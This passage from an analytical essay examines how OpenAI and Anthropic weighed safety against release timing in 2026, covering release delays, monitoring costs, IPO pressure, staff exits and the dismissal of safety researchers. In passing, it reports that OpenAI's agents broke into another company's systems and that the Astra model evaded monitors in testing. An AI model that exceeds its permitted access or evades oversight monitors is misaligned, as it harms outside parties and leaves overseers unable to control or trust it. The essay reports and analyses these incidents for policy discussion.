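The Astra figure is an upper limit, because OpenAI had announced no earlier launch date. The company admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face incident on 21 July and released Astra 44 days later, so the slowdown that followed the incident can't have delayed the model by much more than that. The low end of the GPT-6.1 range is counted from the end of October and the high end from the beginning of October, both to 17 November, when OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report on the next version.

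The monitoring may turn out to be more expensive than the delays because it continues after a pause ends. OpenAI now checks Astra's work whenever a customer's task involves tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost". If this monitoring added a similar 20% overhead, every $1bn of computing for such tasks would require another $200m. A rival that skipped the monitoring could charge less or spend the money on training.

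It is unclear whether rivals gained from OpenAI's August slowdown. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI announced it days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safeguards were good enough to continue. The slowdown could have given Anthropic a few weeks' advantage with some customers. But OpenAI returned with its most capable model so far, and in mid-September both companies' leaders called for a slower pace. Anthropic's success that autumn had too many other possible causes to be attributed to OpenAI's slowdown.

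These delays refute the strongest version of the race argument, in which a company can never wait, because OpenAI slowed down while its closest rival was publicly declining to. They fit a more moderate version, in which competition limits how long a company will wait. The delays of a few weeks were also much shorter than the 12-month delay in Gan's model, which all three companies had to accept and which still left a high risk of catastrophe.

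OpenAI tightened its rules after a public embarrassment, when newspapers reported that its agents had broken into another company's systems. It may have been protecting its reputation, learning from experience as iterative deployment is supposed to allow, or both. A better test of a company's motives would be whether it delays a release by six months or more over a danger that only outsiders would suffer, with a careless rival close behind. Neither company has yet announced such a delay.

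### Investors waiting for the next model

The companies made these choices as the largest stock market listings in the industry's history approached. Anthropic filed confidentially for its listing in June 2026, and three days later it announced that AI was on the way to improving itself and that the world needed a way to slow down. Less than a week after that, OpenAI announced its own filing, and on the same day its leaders published a plan to automate AI research that similarly called for a global body that could slow development if necessary.

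*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both aiming for valuations in the trillions of dollars, which put them under pressure to keep producing better models. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, money that someone has to earn back. Customers can also switch to cheaper models with published weights, so even if OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to slow down together, they would still have reason to worry about other rivals.

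A planned stock market listing encourages some caution as well as speed. Buyers of the shares would bear the cost of any future lawsuits, and an AI company that caused a disaster shortly before its listing might have to cancel it. Investors therefore have a reason to want the company to be careful enough to avoid a scandal this year, but less reason to pay for research on a danger that may appear after they have sold their shares.

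The money affects staff too, since many of them own shares. At least one, Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, thought the risk mattered more. Shortly before a listing, he wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of getting through safely, though one employee can't make that trade for the company.

### Leaving, staying and being dismissed

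Umoh's *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* describes worried employees as choosing between "exit" (leaving) and "voice" (staying to argue), terms the economist Albert Hirschman made famous. Coxon chose to leave. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI responded that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

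Robinson's criticism carries some weight because his job gave him an unusually good view of how the company tested its models. But he left within weeks of OpenAI's most cautious decisions. The shelving of GPT-6.1 may have been an exception to a bad culture, or the culture may have been improving and he had lost patience with it. The word "broken" is too general to show which explanation is right.

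On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company told the Associated Press that an investigation found they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was his job.

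Both accounts could be partly true. A company that holds dangerous and valuable secrets needs rules about who may share them, and an employee can break those rules with good intentions. But OpenAI had let METR study records of the summer's incidents, so it did not forbid all contact with METR. In September, Altman had also promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. Without the messages, outsiders cannot tell whether the three went beyond what OpenAI had allowed.

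The dismissals could discourage other staff from raising safety concerns regardless of who was right. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. An engineer who thinks that raising a concern with an evaluator has a 10% chance of ending her career at OpenAI may not mention a problem she is only half sure of, even though that is often the best time to hear about it. Anthropic's policy addresses part of this by promising to protect staff who report breaches of the policy and not to use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

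### What stays inside the company

The public learns about staff disputes when somebody leaves, and about delays when a company wants credit for them or has to explain a missing product. Most other decisions about safety and release dates never become public.

Under OpenAI's framework, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leaders "can approve or reject" its advice, and a board committee oversees them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide whether the risk is acceptable. If their case rests heavily on the danger that other companies' AI creates anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it. Anthropic has since let the trust request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. This lets the trust check the founders' judgement before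 any dispute over the board.

The companies publish a good deal about the models they release, including embarrassing test results such as Astra's evasion of the monitors. They say much less about how they choose between safety and release dates. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that the company records its reasons for accepting a risk, but OpenAI had not published the release date it originally wanted for Astra. Leike complained in 2024 that his safety team was denied computing power it asked for, but outsiders cannot see how large such shortfalls are.

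The public record is hard to interpret because companies and former employees can choose which decisions to disclose. If safety staff ask for a delay ten times in a year and leaders agree three times, the company can appear to listen every time by announcing only those three, while a former employee who describes only two of the refusals can make it appear never to listen. Each company could publish how often its leaders overruled safety staff, and how long they postponed a release when they agreed, without revealing technical secrets.
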